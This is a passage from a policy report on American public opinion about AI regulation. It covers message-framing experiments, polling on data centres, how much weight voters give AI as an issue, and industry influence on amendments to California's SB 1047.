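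People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly than others did. Many legislators and their advisers belong to this group, which helps explain why officials may be less cautious than voters. But the group was also more in favour of government authority over companies, so its views don't simply match the industry's.

Two other experiments tested messages more directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early one in which Americans read different messages about an arms race with China. Most messages did little to change their preferences, but one led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

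The other was aimed at legislators, who received emails about AI policy from a civil society organisation. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), emails with a story, such as one about competition with China or a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, got 30% more engagement than emails with basic information about the organisation. If 10% of legislators engaged with the basic email, for example, 13% would engage with one that included a story. Factual material worked equally well. Engagement meant actions such as opening a link or registering for a webinar, and legislators who do these things may still vote against the organisation's position.

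None of these experiments tested the patchwork argument or the charge of fear-mongering, so the evidence on both comes from ordinary polls.

### Votes on data centres

Data centres give voters a more concrete way to object to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it.

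Opposition to data centres and ballot measures on them, including those of November 2026, are poor guides to views on frontier safety law. Someone worried about electricity bills can vote against a data centre without caring whether an AI lab hires an auditor, and someone who wants strict audits may welcome the local jobs. A ban in one county wouldn't stop a developer from training the same model elsewhere.

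Opposition to data centres also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with guardrails. The guardrails included retraining for workers and protection against extreme risks, so we can't tell which of them reduced support for a ban.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centres bring jobs and help the country compete with China. Support exceeded opposition by 44 points for the reply that more could be built but technology companies should pay their fair share, and by only 4 points for the reply that construction should slow or stop. A campaign for conditions on data centres may therefore win more support than a campaign against them.

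### Why broad support decides few votes

In an October 2026 Navigator Research poll, 21% of people named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

For a rough estimate of what this means for a legislator, suppose that people who want more regulation and people who want less are equally likely to put AI in their top five issues. Of every 1,000 voters who consider AI a priority or not, about 139 would then both want more regulation and consider AI a priority (66% × 21%), while 25 would want less and consider it a priority. If one in ten of each group switched candidates over the issue, a legislator who opposed regulation would lose about 14 votes and gain 2 or 3. That net loss, a little over 1% of the vote, would matter only in a close race. With the December 2025 figures,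 the legislator would have lost only about 4 votes.

The true effect on frontier safety laws is probably smaller, because some of the 21% care mostly about jobs or fake content. Californians gave a more direct answer in July 2024, when 47% said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the legislator, but many of them may have planned to anyway.

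As Stigler's theory assumes, companies have far more at stake than any single voter. They can also pay people to read every draft of a bill. A legislator can please the majority by voting for an AI safety law after narrowing its requirements to satisfy the companies.

Public opinion has especially little influence when legislators amend a bill. According to AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, Californians disagreed with the changes Anthropic wanted in SB 1047, but Wiener still made several of them.
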